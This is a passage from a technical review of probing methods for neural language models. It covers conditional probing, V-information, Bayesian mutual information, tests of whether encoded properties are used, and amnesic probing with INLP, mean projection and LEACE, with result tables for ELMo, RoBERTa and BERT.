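Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives a similar example with part-of-speech tags. A probe on fixed word vectors tags 75 per cent of a sentence correctly but gives "record" the same tag whether it is a noun or a verb. A second representation encodes a word's tag only when it differs from the word's usual one, and a probe on this representation alone scores 25 per cent. Subtracting the first score from the second gives −50 points, while conditional probing gives +25.

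The distinction also helps to explain why Pimentel and colleagues found negative gains for BERT over fastText. Hewitt and colleagues point out that these gains came from subtracting the scores of two separate probes. BERT's vector may determine the word without making everything in the fastText vector easy to extract. Giving one probe both vectors would solve that problem, but the probe could still overfit with little data.

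A representation can have a positive conditional score without being informative by itself. Suppose the baseline is an encrypted message, the representation is its key, and the probes can decrypt the message to predict its topic. The key alone reveals nothing about the topic, but its conditional score includes all the information that decryption makes available.

### Results for ELMo and RoBERTa

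Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to predict five properties of English text. Four were properties of words: coarse tags (17 parts of speech), fine tags, dependency labels and names. The fifth was whether a sentence's sentiment was positive or negative. The baseline was each network's input layer, which doesn't depend on context. The table gives their results for ELMo in bits.

| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Subtraction: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
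|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Names | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang had suggested that layer 1's higher tagging accuracy might come from easier access to the word's identity. Conditional probing gives the word's input vector to both probes, which reduces layer 1's lead on coarse tags from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Easier access to the word therefore seems to explain about half of the difference.

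The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, with 12 layers above its input layer. The figures below are differences between the V-entropies that Hewitt and colleagues report.

| Layer | Coarse tags: subtraction | Coarse tags: conditional | Dependency labels: subtraction | Dependency labels: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.641 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.841 | 0.873 |
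| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.835 | 0.868 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.722 | 0.784 |

The information about coarse tags falls by 0.044 bits between layers 4 and 12 when measured by subtraction, but by only 0.007 bits when measured conditionally. The upper layers keep nearly all the tag information that comes from context, and the information that becomes harder to extract was mostly already in the input layer. Conditioning makes less difference for dependency labels, where the fall shrinks from 0.119 bits to 0.089, and it hardly changes the pattern for names and sentiment.

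Accuracy on coarse tags shows the same pattern. Between layers 4 and 12, it falls from 97.6 to 96.9 per cent when the probe receives only that layer's vector, and from 97.7 to 97.5 per cent when it also receives the input layer's vector. The new finding therefore comes from giving the probe both vectors, not from measuring in bits.

The results also allow a rough check of their precision. An extra input can't raise the true V-entropy, so a conditional score should never be lower than the score by subtraction. But for sentiment at ELMo's layer 1, the conditional score is 0.17 bits and the score by subtraction is 0.18. For names at RoBERTa's layer 8, the probe's loss was higher with both vectors (0.171 bits) than with layer 8 alone (0.168). Differences of a few thousandths of a bit, such as the fall of 0.007 in the conditional score for tags, may therefore be noise.

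### When the data change

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, showed that a conditional score can fall because the data have become less informative, even if the representation is as good as before. Garg trained small transformers to estimate an overall effect from several studies, given each study's result and its sampling variance, a measure of random error. The transformers had to infer how much the studies truly differed.

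Garg then probed the largest transformer for the studies' total precision, which depends on both sources of variation. The baseline was the sampling variances alone. Garg scored the probes by *R*², the share of the target's variation that a probe predicts. For linear probes that predict a number with fixed Gaussian uncertainty, *R*² is V-information divided by the target's variance, a special case that Xu and colleagues had worked out.

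| Data | Conditional gain | Most that the full input could add | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.58 | 0.62 | 95% |
| More sampling error | 0.31 | 0.33 | 95% |

The conditional gain nearly halves, which makes the representation look worse even though it still captures the same share of what was available. A linear probe on summary features of the full input could also add only about half as much as before. Garg recommends reporting this upper limit alongside the baseline. The comparison of ELMo's layers doesn't have this problem, because both layers process the same text.

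### Hewitt's account of what a system knows

Hewitt defends V-information with the broader claim that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". One argument compares two ways of specifying a prime number. The first is 2^*k* − 1, for a *k* that makes this number prime, and the second is the next prime after it. Each description picks out exactly one number. But there is a fast method for writing out the digits of the first and no known fast method for the second, so Hewitt feels that we know only the first.

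Another argument uses three imaginary boxes, each of which takes a long logical formula as input. It may be extremely hard to find true-or-false values that make the formula true.

- The **gold box** gives a solution in 0s and 1s if there is one.
- The **unk box** gives the same solution in two nonsense words, and a coin toss when the box was built decided which word means 1.
- The **id box** gives every formula a unique number.

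The id box preserves all the information in the formula but does nothing to help solve it, so Hewitt says it has no knowledge of solutions. The unk box solves the formula, and a simple decoder can translate its answers. Hewitt thinks neural networks are often like the unk box, with the probe as the decoder.

One objection is that the network may not use the information to make its own predictions. Hewitt replies that people adapt networks for many purposes and may never use the original predictions, so it is worth knowing what they can extract. This justifies studying ease of extraction for its own sake, but it doesn't show that the network depends on the property.

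Another objection is that a network would seem to gain knowledge whenever someone invented a better probe. Hewitt suggests either accepting this or treating each successful probe as proof of a lower bound on what the network knows.

A network with random weights is a harder case for this account. In the earlier experiments, probes tagged words more accurately from an untrained LSTM than from the ELMo layer beneath it, because the LSTM mixes in information about neighbouring words. By Hewitt's standard, the random network therefore counts as knowing something about parts of speech. Hewitt could use the untrained network as the baseline, since the account allows any baseline, but then what a system "knows" depends on the researcher's choice of both baseline and probe family.

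### What justifies a probe family?

Hewitt and colleagues regard the probe family as a hypothesis about how a network stores a property. A linear family, for example, is the hypothesis that a weighted sum of the vector's numbers is enough to recover the property. Hewitt and Christopher Manning had earlier proposed that the distance between two words in a grammatical tree corresponds to the squared distance between their vectors after a linear transformation. Other researchers then tested different geometries. On this view, a small family is valuable because its success is more surprising and reveals more about how the network stores the property.

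Garg's results for the Othello network show how such a hypothesis can fail or succeed. Garg added a baseline that recorded who placed each disc but ignored later flips, in which a move turns the opponent's discs to the player's colour. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes in per cent.

| Labels | Baseline | Network | Both | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 76.8 | 74.5 | 76.7 | −0.1 |
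| Mine, theirs or empty | 80.8 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 18.0 |

A linear probe extracts nearly all the information that the flips add when discs are labeled as the current player's or the opponent's, but it extracts nothing beyond the record of placements when they are labeled black or white. The linear hypothesis therefore holds only for the first set of labels. Someone who had tested only black and white might have concluded that the network didn't track the flips.

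Treating the family as a hypothesis doesn't determine which family to use when measuring how much a network encodes. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a correct family and say that the choice should rest on reasons outside the theory. One could base the choice on what the network itself can extract. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, includes a similar requirement in its definition of a representation, that the model itself must be able to exploit the information. It proposes probes as a simple test, but a successful probe shows only that the probe can exploit the information. The architectural bottleneck principle is meant to address this problem by giving the probe the form of one of the network's components.

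A stricter option is to use one of the network's own components without further training. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares a linear probe at each layer with the model's own output layer, applied to the same vector. If the probe predicts the target word better, the vector contains information that the output layer doesn't yet express. This comparison works only when the label is something the model could output. The output layer is also a single fixed function with no option to ignore its input, so its score isn't V-information in Xu and colleagues' sense and could be negative.

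*From Entropy to Epiplexity* limits the observer's computing resources rather than choosing a family of probes. It distinguishes between patterns that such an observer can learn and content that looks random to it. The limit therefore depends less on one type of probe, but a researcher must still decide how much computation to allow.

### Limited data instead of a limited family

V-information assumes that the reader has already found the best function in V. Decrypting the encrypted message with one particular key is fast, so if V includes that computation, the message has high V-information even for a reader who doesn't know which key is right. Xu and colleagues avoid this result by taking V to be ordinary language-processing functions. Hewitt and colleagues state that V-information doesn't measure how many examples it takes to find a good probe.

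Pimentel and Cotterell, who had helped to propose mutual information as the goal of probing in 2020, revised that position in 2021 by making the number of examples part of the definition. They describe a probe as a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior over its weights and updates it after seeing a set *d* of labelled examples. If *H*_θ is the agent's cross-entropy on real text, the Bayesian mutual information is

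*I*_θ(*R* → *T* | *d*) = *H*_θ(*T* | *d*) − *H*_θ(*T* | *R*, *d*).

Unlike V-information, this can be negative. Suppose that *R* and *T* are independent fair coin tosses but the agent starts out believing that they match two-thirds of the time. Without *R*, its cross-entropy is 1 bit. With *R*, it is

−½ log₂(2/3) − ½ log₂(1/3) ≈ 1.085 bits.

The information is −0.085 bits because a false belief leads the agent to misuse *R*. If the average were over the agent's own beliefs instead of the true probabilities, *R* would seem to provide 0.08 bits.

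Processing the input can also help such an agent. In Pimentel and Cotterell's example, the label depends on how far a count is above or below its average, but the agent doesn't know the average. It predicts better if someone subtracts the average first, although this adds no Shannon information.

They also proved that, under certain conditions, as the number of examples grows, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information if the agent's family includes the true probabilities, and V-information for that family if it doesn't. V-information therefore describes what a family of probes can extract with unlimited examples, while the Bayesian measure describes what it can extract from a finite number.

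The Bayesian measure limits data but not computation. An ideal Bayesian agent could find the right key by testing every possible key against a modest number of labelled messages, however long that took, but a real probe trained by gradient descent would almost certainly fail.

Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on datasets ranging from one example to a whole corpus in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. In English, ALBERT provided more information than BERT or RoBERTa. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT provided about as much information on tags as fastText. Fixed random vectors for each word were much harder to learn from than fastText, but with enough data they provided almost as much information. This fits the theory, since both kinds of vector identify the word.

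The learning curves also led Pimentel and Cotterell to reject the call for harder tasks in *Pareto Probing*, which they had co-written. Even part-of-speech tagging was difficult when the probes had few examples, so the task could still distinguish between representations.

They argue that their measure is better than description length and surplus description length because it approaches a finite value as the amount of data grows, while the other two grow without limit. Surplus description length grows without limit when the tolerated loss equals the true uncertainty, but Whitney and colleagues' version stops growing if the probe can reach the tolerated loss.

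*Pareto Probing* had also criticised description length for depending on a prior, and the Bayesian measure has the same weakness when data are limited. Pimentel and Cotterell gave the MLP's weights a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 10, and blame weak priors for the overfitting that produced negative scores on small datasets. A different prior could therefore change the scores most when data are limited, which is also when the new measure differs most from V-information.

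## Properties a model encodes but does not need: Ravichander et al., 2020

The measures so far describe what a probe can extract from a representation, but they don't test whether the network needed that information for the task it learned. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which a chosen property could not help with the task, and then probed the networks for that property.

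### Training with one property held constant

The networks learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis sentence follows from a premise sentence, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The boy walked to school" entails "The boy moved". The standard dataset, MultiNLI, has 392,702 training pairs. Ravichander and colleagues used a parser to pick out the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense can't help with any decision in this set because it never varies. They built two more sets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. The three sets had between 43,178 and 102,452 training pairs. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

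Ravichander et al. tried four ways of turning a sentence's GloVe word vectors into a single vector. One added them up. The other three ran a bidirectional LSTM over them and took its last state, the average of its states, or the largest value in each dimension across its states. The probe was an MLP with 200 hidden units. Its test sentences had different target words from its training sentences (different main verbs, in the case of tense), so it could not succeed by memorising words.

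The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 50.

| Sentence vector | Tense: ordinary data | Tense: held constant | Subject number: ordinary | Subject number: constant | Object number: ordinary | Object number: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of words | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| LSTM, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
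| LSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Holding a property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.8 points on average, and by 2.6 at most. The networks trained this way were at least as good at inference on matching test pairs in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

The property was not perfectly constant, because the parser's labels agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 88 to 89 per cent of the time. Ordinary MultiNLI pairs also may not require tense or number, in which case the two kinds of network differed less than the design suggests. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has reliable data on which properties a real task requires. Despite these problems, the results still show that high probe accuracy does not mean a model needs a property, since the probes scored about 80 per cent on tense when it had almost no chance of being useful.

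### Where the information came from

The GloVe vectors were an obvious possible source of the encoded properties, since they already contain a good deal of grammatical information. So Ravichander and colleagues also trained some networks with random word vectors, which the networks adjusted while learning the inference task. The table gives the range of probe accuracy across the four kinds of sentence vector.

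| Property | GloVe, all of MultiNLI | Random start, all of MultiNLI | Random start, ordinary sample | Random start, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 74.6–83.7 | 60.1–63.0 | 61.1–63.9 | 61.4–63.1 |
| Subject number | 71.8–76.9 | 67.0–69.5 | 67.3–70.3 | 67.0–70.6 |
| Object number | 68.5–75.4 | 61.3–64.7 | 63.6–64.7 | 62.0–64.3 |

Most of the information about tense evidently came from GloVe. Comparing the two tables supports this. For all three LSTM vectors and all three properties, probes did worse on networks trained on the whole of MultiNLI than on networks trained on the smaller ordinary samples. With the last state, accuracy on subject number fell from 81.5 to 71.8 per cent. More training on inference seems to have removed some of the information from the word vectors.

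Some information remained without GloVe, and again it made little difference whether the property had varied in training. But Ravichander and colleagues did not probe an untrained encoder, so these figures don't measure how much of the remainder came from training. Work on images suggests that an untrained network could supply much of it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used pictures of a large letter made up of copies of a smaller one. Linear probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained vision network, AlexNet, identified either letter more than 60 per cent of the time, against 4.3 per cent by chance. Training the network to recognise one of the letters made the other harder to extract, but probes still identified it more often than chance.

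### An artificial task with a useless letter

It is hard to tell what a task requires when it uses real sentences, so Ravichander and colleagues invented a task with a known rule. The premise and hypothesis were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and the premise "entailed" the hypothesis if both began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* after the first letter of some strings, following one of four patterns, and probed an LSTM for whether a string contained *c*.

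The table's third column gives probe accuracy after ordinary training, in per cent. The last column gives the range after adversarial training, which was meant to remove the information. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Dataset | Strings that contain *c* | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half | 90.3 | 94.5–100.0 |
| Uncorrelated | Premises that begin with *a* | 93.6 | 62.3–100.0 |
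| Partial explanation | Premises and hypotheses that begin with *a* | 91.1 | 68.8–100.0 |
| Full explanation | Both strings of every entailed pair | 100.0 | 87.0–98.7 |

By these descriptions, only the noise dataset makes *c* useless. In the uncorrelated one, *c* by itself doesn't predict the answer, but a premise contains it exactly when its first letter is *a*, so a network could check for *c* instead of reading that letter. In the partial one, it could do the same for both strings. (The paper's own figures for the partial dataset are puzzling, since they imply that nearly all the strings had the same label for *c*, when about half should contain it.)

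The noise result is therefore the most informative. The LSTM answered every test pair correctly even though *c* was scattered at random, so its answers on them cannot have depended on *c*. The probe still detected *c* 90 per cent of the time. Smaller LSTMs solved the task equally well but retained less information about *c*, which suggests that spare capacity lets a network keep information it doesn't need. Larger probes were not reliably more accurate.

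For adversarial training, Ravichander and colleagues added a second classifier, the adversary, trained to detect *c* from the sentence vector. They reversed its error signal before passing it back to the LSTM, which trained the LSTM to make the adversary fail while still learning the main task. Then they trained a fresh probe. On the noise dataset, the adversary did no better than guessing, but the sentence vector still encoded *c*, and the fresh probe detected it more accurately than after ordinary training. On the uncorrelated and partial datasets, some settings removed much of the information and others removed none. The LSTM remained at least 98 per cent accurate on the main task throughout.

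Even if adversarial training worked better, it could show only that a network didn't need a property, by removing the property without reducing accuracy. A drop in accuracy wouldn't show that the network needed the property, because the cause may be damage to something else.

These experiments show that a probe can detect a property with high accuracy even when the task doesn't need it. The experiments on real sentences can't show whether a network uses such a property anyway. Every test pair for the past-tense networks was in the past tense, so a network whose answers would change with the tense could still have scored just as well. Testing for this requires changing either the input's tense or the network's activations, and later researchers took the second approach.

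### Whether "encodes" should require use

The LSTM in the noise experiment encodes the letter *c* if "encodes" means that a probe can extract it, but not if it means that the network's answers depend on it.

Hewitt's account of what a system knows fits the first definition, and some philosophers require even less. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that links representation to carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. If representation requires only this, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation. Ravichander and colleagues accept, much as Hewitt does, that probing can reveal what information is available to people who reuse a network's vectors for new tasks.

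*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "encoding" for the part of the vector space that a model relies on to extract a property. If a probe finds the property somewhere the model doesn't rely on, the paper calls the encoding "spurious". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which should then be tested with causal experiments.

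Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort definitions of representation into three levels: representations as information, as usable and as used. Their review, *Use and usability*, written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, argues that no level is more correct than the others, because each suits different research. The information level is simple to apply but counts a great many things as representations. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a patch of texture all at once.

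This tolerance is reasonable as long as the conclusion matches the definition. To train a new classifier on a network's vectors, it is enough to know what can be extracted from them. But anyone who explains the network's answers by saying that it encodes tense is claiming that the network uses tense, and the noise experiment shows how badly a probe can mislead them.

Lasri and colleagues also call extractability a necessary condition for use, citing the data-processing inequality, but that inequality guarantees only that a used property is present. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between extractability and use in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. The experiment replaced some of a network's activations with those from another image. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the objects, but replacing these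 vectors did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the object vectors changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. These middle-layer vectors may have carried some intermediate signal rather than the count itself, and replacement alone can't distinguish the two.

### Harding's conditions for representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) makes the most detailed attempt to turn the philosophical debate into tests for language models. Harding proposes that a network's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information for its task, and the activations could misrepresent it. Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

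A representation must carry **information** about the property because it is supposed to explain how a system succeeds, and it could hardly do so if it were unrelated to the property. One probe with a low enough loss on new examples satisfies this condition, which is very easy to meet if, as Pimentel and colleagues argued, contextual vectors keep all the information in the sentence. The more serious objection is that the probe may have found something else that merely correlates with the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested probes on artificial representations that lacked the property. The probes scored about 50 per cent when the property was unrelated to the network's main task, but their accuracy rose as the two became more correlated. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022), probes for gender and number were nearly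 perfect on the vectors of nouns but did worse on counterfactual versions of the sentences. The drop was largest when the probes read a single vector for the whole sentence.

*Representation in large language models* replies that a correlated feature still carries information about the property, just as cells that respond to patterns on the retina carry information about objects. This defends the condition but weakens it, because activations then carry information about every property that correlates with the right one.

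The condition of **use** excludes by-products such as the letter *c*. To test it, Harding proposes changing the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while the predictions of probes for other properties barely change. The network's output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent after "the man with the children". If the change removes the information about whether the subject is singular, "is" and "are" should become about equally likely. A switch to "was" would suggest that the change had damaged something else.

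It is hard to decide which probes are plausible, because they stand in for the way the network's later layers read the vector, which nobody knows. Harding suggests linear probes that are no bigger than necessary, but regards the full answer as an open problem. The test was meant to go beyond the argument about probe complexity, but choosing its probes raises that argument again.

An unchanged output is also weak evidence that a property is unused. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which later parts of a network partly made up for attention heads that researchers had disabled. Harding anticipates such back-up mechanisms and suggests looking at the next layer's predictions instead of the final output. *Representation in large language models* objects to tying use to a single task, since a map of Toronto explains how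 someone gets between any two places in the city, not just how they made one trip.

Harding requires that **misrepresentation** be possible because representations should explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations encode "waltzes" as a verb. If a researcher shifts the activations until the probes label the word a noun, and nothing else changes, BERT should become more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

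One objection is that mistakes in a representation don't always correspond to failures at a task. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a driver who never leaves the highways, for whom a map that is right only about highways is as good as a perfect one. It adds that a perfect map doesn't help someone who misreads it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) raise a deeper problem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. If activations get their meaning from their causal role, a network that makes a mistake can always be described as following a slightly different rule that includes the exception, so that it misrepresents nothing. To call the activations mistaken, a researcher has to prefer a simpler rule that fits the network less exactly, perhaps because simpler rules tend to predict better. For example, knowing from a dictionary that "waltzes" is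 a noun here doesn't settle whether BERT's activations mean "verb" or "verb, or a noun that looks like one".

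## Removing a property to see whether the model uses it: amnesic probing, 2020-2021

Ravichander and colleagues had shown that a probe can detect a property the network doesn't need, but they couldn't show which properties a network does use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to find out by deleting a property from BERT's vectors and measuring how much worse BERT became at predicting words. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse when that information is removed.

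### Removing one direction at a time

Elazar and colleagues deleted properties with iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, a method that *Null It Out* (2020) had proposed for stopping classifiers from using attributes such as gender. The whole test runs as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the directions that the classifier ignores, called its nullspace.
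3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, remove the directions it uses, and repeat.
4. Stop when a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Put the altered vectors back into BERT and compare its word predictions with the original ones.

With two labels, a linear classifier uses a single direction *w*. The projection subtracts from each vector *x* the part that lies along *w*:

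*x*′ = *x* − (*w*·*x*) *w* / ‖*w*‖².

If *w* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and *x* = (2, 1), the classifier's score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from *x* leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Subtracting each vector's score times *w* from it brings every score to 0, so this classifier can no longer tell the vectors apart.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the projection because a new classifier can often still predict the property after one round, since several directions in a long vector may each partly reveal it. With more than two labels, each round removes up to one direction per label, so 13 rounds with 45 part-of-speech tags remove 585 directions.

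### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues removed six properties from BERT's last layer. In the first experiments, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was 94 per cent before any removal.

Deleting hundreds of directions could ruin the predictions regardless of what those directions encoded, so Elazar and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the second, they removed the property and then restored it by attaching 32 numbers representing the correct label to each altered vector and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

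The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last three columns are for word prediction.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Property removed | Random directions removed | Property restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Names | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
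| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The result for coarse tags is the most convincing. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5, and restoring the tags reversed the drop. The evidence is poor for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that dependency labels are also important for word prediction. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing the labels did, and restoring the labels brought it back only to 73.8 per cent. They accept that removing the labels must have removed other features too.

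Adding the correct labels to intact vectors raised word-prediction accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so the restored scores should be compared with a benchmark higher than 94. By that standard, accuracy did not fully recover for fine tags either.

Elazar and colleagues then hid each word, as in BERT's training, which lowered BERT's accuracy to about 57 per cent. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered it further to 33.3 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent after random removal. For dependency labels, accuracy was 4.67 per cent after both targeted and random removal, so by the experiment's own standard there was no evidence that BERT used them. Removing phrase boundaries now made a small difference, of 0.8 and 1.5 points.

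Removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy far more on grammatical words than on others. Accuracy on hidden conjunctions fell from 78 to 4 per cent and on determiners from 82 to 17, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. BERT began to predict content words in place of grammatical ones, such as "rotate" for "and" and "final" for "a". Among about 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number it replaced with a noun or verb rose from 200 to 3,982. One would expect this mistake from a model that had lost part-of-speech information, and it is better evidence that BERT uses that information than the fall in average accuracy is.

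### Did probe accuracy track importance?

Elazar and colleagues report that a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with its importance. They give a Spearman correlation of 8.5, evidently on a scale of 100, so it is close to zero. But this figure is based on six properties, and with six, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The result is also fragile. Dependency labels have the lowest probe accuracy and the greatest loss, but removing random directions instead produced most of that loss too. Without dependency labels, the correlation between probe accuracy and loss in the table is 0.6. Names have the highest probe accuracy, but always guessing the most common label scores 86.1 per cent on that task. Ranking all six properties by how far the probe beats such guessing gives a correlation with loss of 0.77.

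The results for phrase boundaries are better evidence. Probes found the boundaries with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, well above the 59 per cent from guessing, yet removing information about them from the last layer slightly improved BERT's predictions of visible words. This shows that a successful probe doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property at that point in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use phrase boundaries earlier, and when the words were hidden, removal harmed predictions most in layers 5 to 7.

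### Removing fewer directions

INLP changes a model's representations more than is needed to remove a property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiments on dependency labels and both kinds of tag, and compared INLP with mean projection and LEACE, which change the representations less.

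Mean projection, which *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested as a replacement for INLP, does not train a classifier. For each label, it takes the average vector of the words with that label and subtracts the average vector of all the other words. It then removes the resulting directions in a single projection, whereas INLP takes many rounds.

*LEACE* (2023) explained why averages are enough. It proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every label has the same average vector. In one direction the argument is short. A linear classifier's average score over a group is its score on the group's average vector, so if the averages are equal, the groups' average scores are equal too. With any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, spreading the scores around their average can only raise the expected loss. The classifier may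 as well ignore the vectors. (A classifier that does no better by such a loss might still rank some examples better than chance, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.)

The LEACE method makes the labels' average vectors equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. Suppose that two labels differ on average only in the first of a vector's two numbers. Both numbers have an overall average of 0. The first has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. Setting the first number to 0 makes the labels' averages equal and changes the vectors by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces the first number with the second, which is the best linear estimate of it. This also makes the averages equal, but the average squared distance is only 1.

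The table shows Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' results with visible words, where BERT's original accuracy was again 94.1 per cent.

| Property | Method | Directions removed | Property removed | Random directions removed | Property restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 87.1 |
| Dependency labels | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| Dependency labels | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 96.6 |
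| Fine tags | INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 92.2 |
| Fine tags | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 96.8 |
| Fine tags | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| Coarse tags | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 | 96.6 |
| Coarse tags | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 96.8 |
| Coarse tags | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 | 96.8 |

With INLP, random removal now did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties. For fine tags this contradicts the original result, partly because INLP happened to need 765 directions this time instead of 585. (The directions overlap, so these counts overstate the damage. In the experiments with hidden words, removing 900 directions lowered the number of independent dimensions by 440.)

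The gentler methods support the claim that BERT uses all three properties, but the effects are much smaller. Removing dependency labels lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of 85 or more. Fine tags now matter most, whereas dependency labels mattered most in the original study. These results support Elazar and colleagues' warning against comparing the importance of properties. They come from a single run of each experiment, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say other runs gave similar results.

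The random control is less demanding here than it looks, because the targeted removals changed the vectors much more while deleting no more directions. With hidden words, removing 12 to 45 random directions left vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means no change of direction. The similarity was 0.78 to 0.88 after mean projection and 0.86 to 0.93 after LEACE. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be due to the size of the change. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a fairer control, in which the random removal takes away as much of the vectors' energy as the targeted one. At layer 11 of BERT, erasing negation shrank the distance between paired sentences by about 10 per cent, while the matched random erasure shrank it by 0.1 per cent.

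The choice of method also affects the layers at which a property seems to matter. *LEACE* reports a similar test with coarse tags and visible words, altering one layer at a time. In that test, INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, had little effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the greatest effect at layer 11, but only after subtracting the effect of random removal. Linear probes, by contrast, find parts of speech most easily in earlier layers.

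Because LEACE does so little damage, it can alter every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing. The LEACE paper applies this to parts of speech in seven language models and measures the loss in bits per byte of text. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while random erasure left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the models depend heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. But the Pythia 12B figure is suspicious, because a baseline that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still predict better than that by using context, so the scrubbing probably damaged something else as well.

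### Information that linear classifiers miss

INLP, mean projection and LEACE prevent only linear classifiers from recovering the property. An MLP or BERT's later layers may still recover it. These methods reduce the usable information for linear probes to about zero, but they may remove little of the mutual information.

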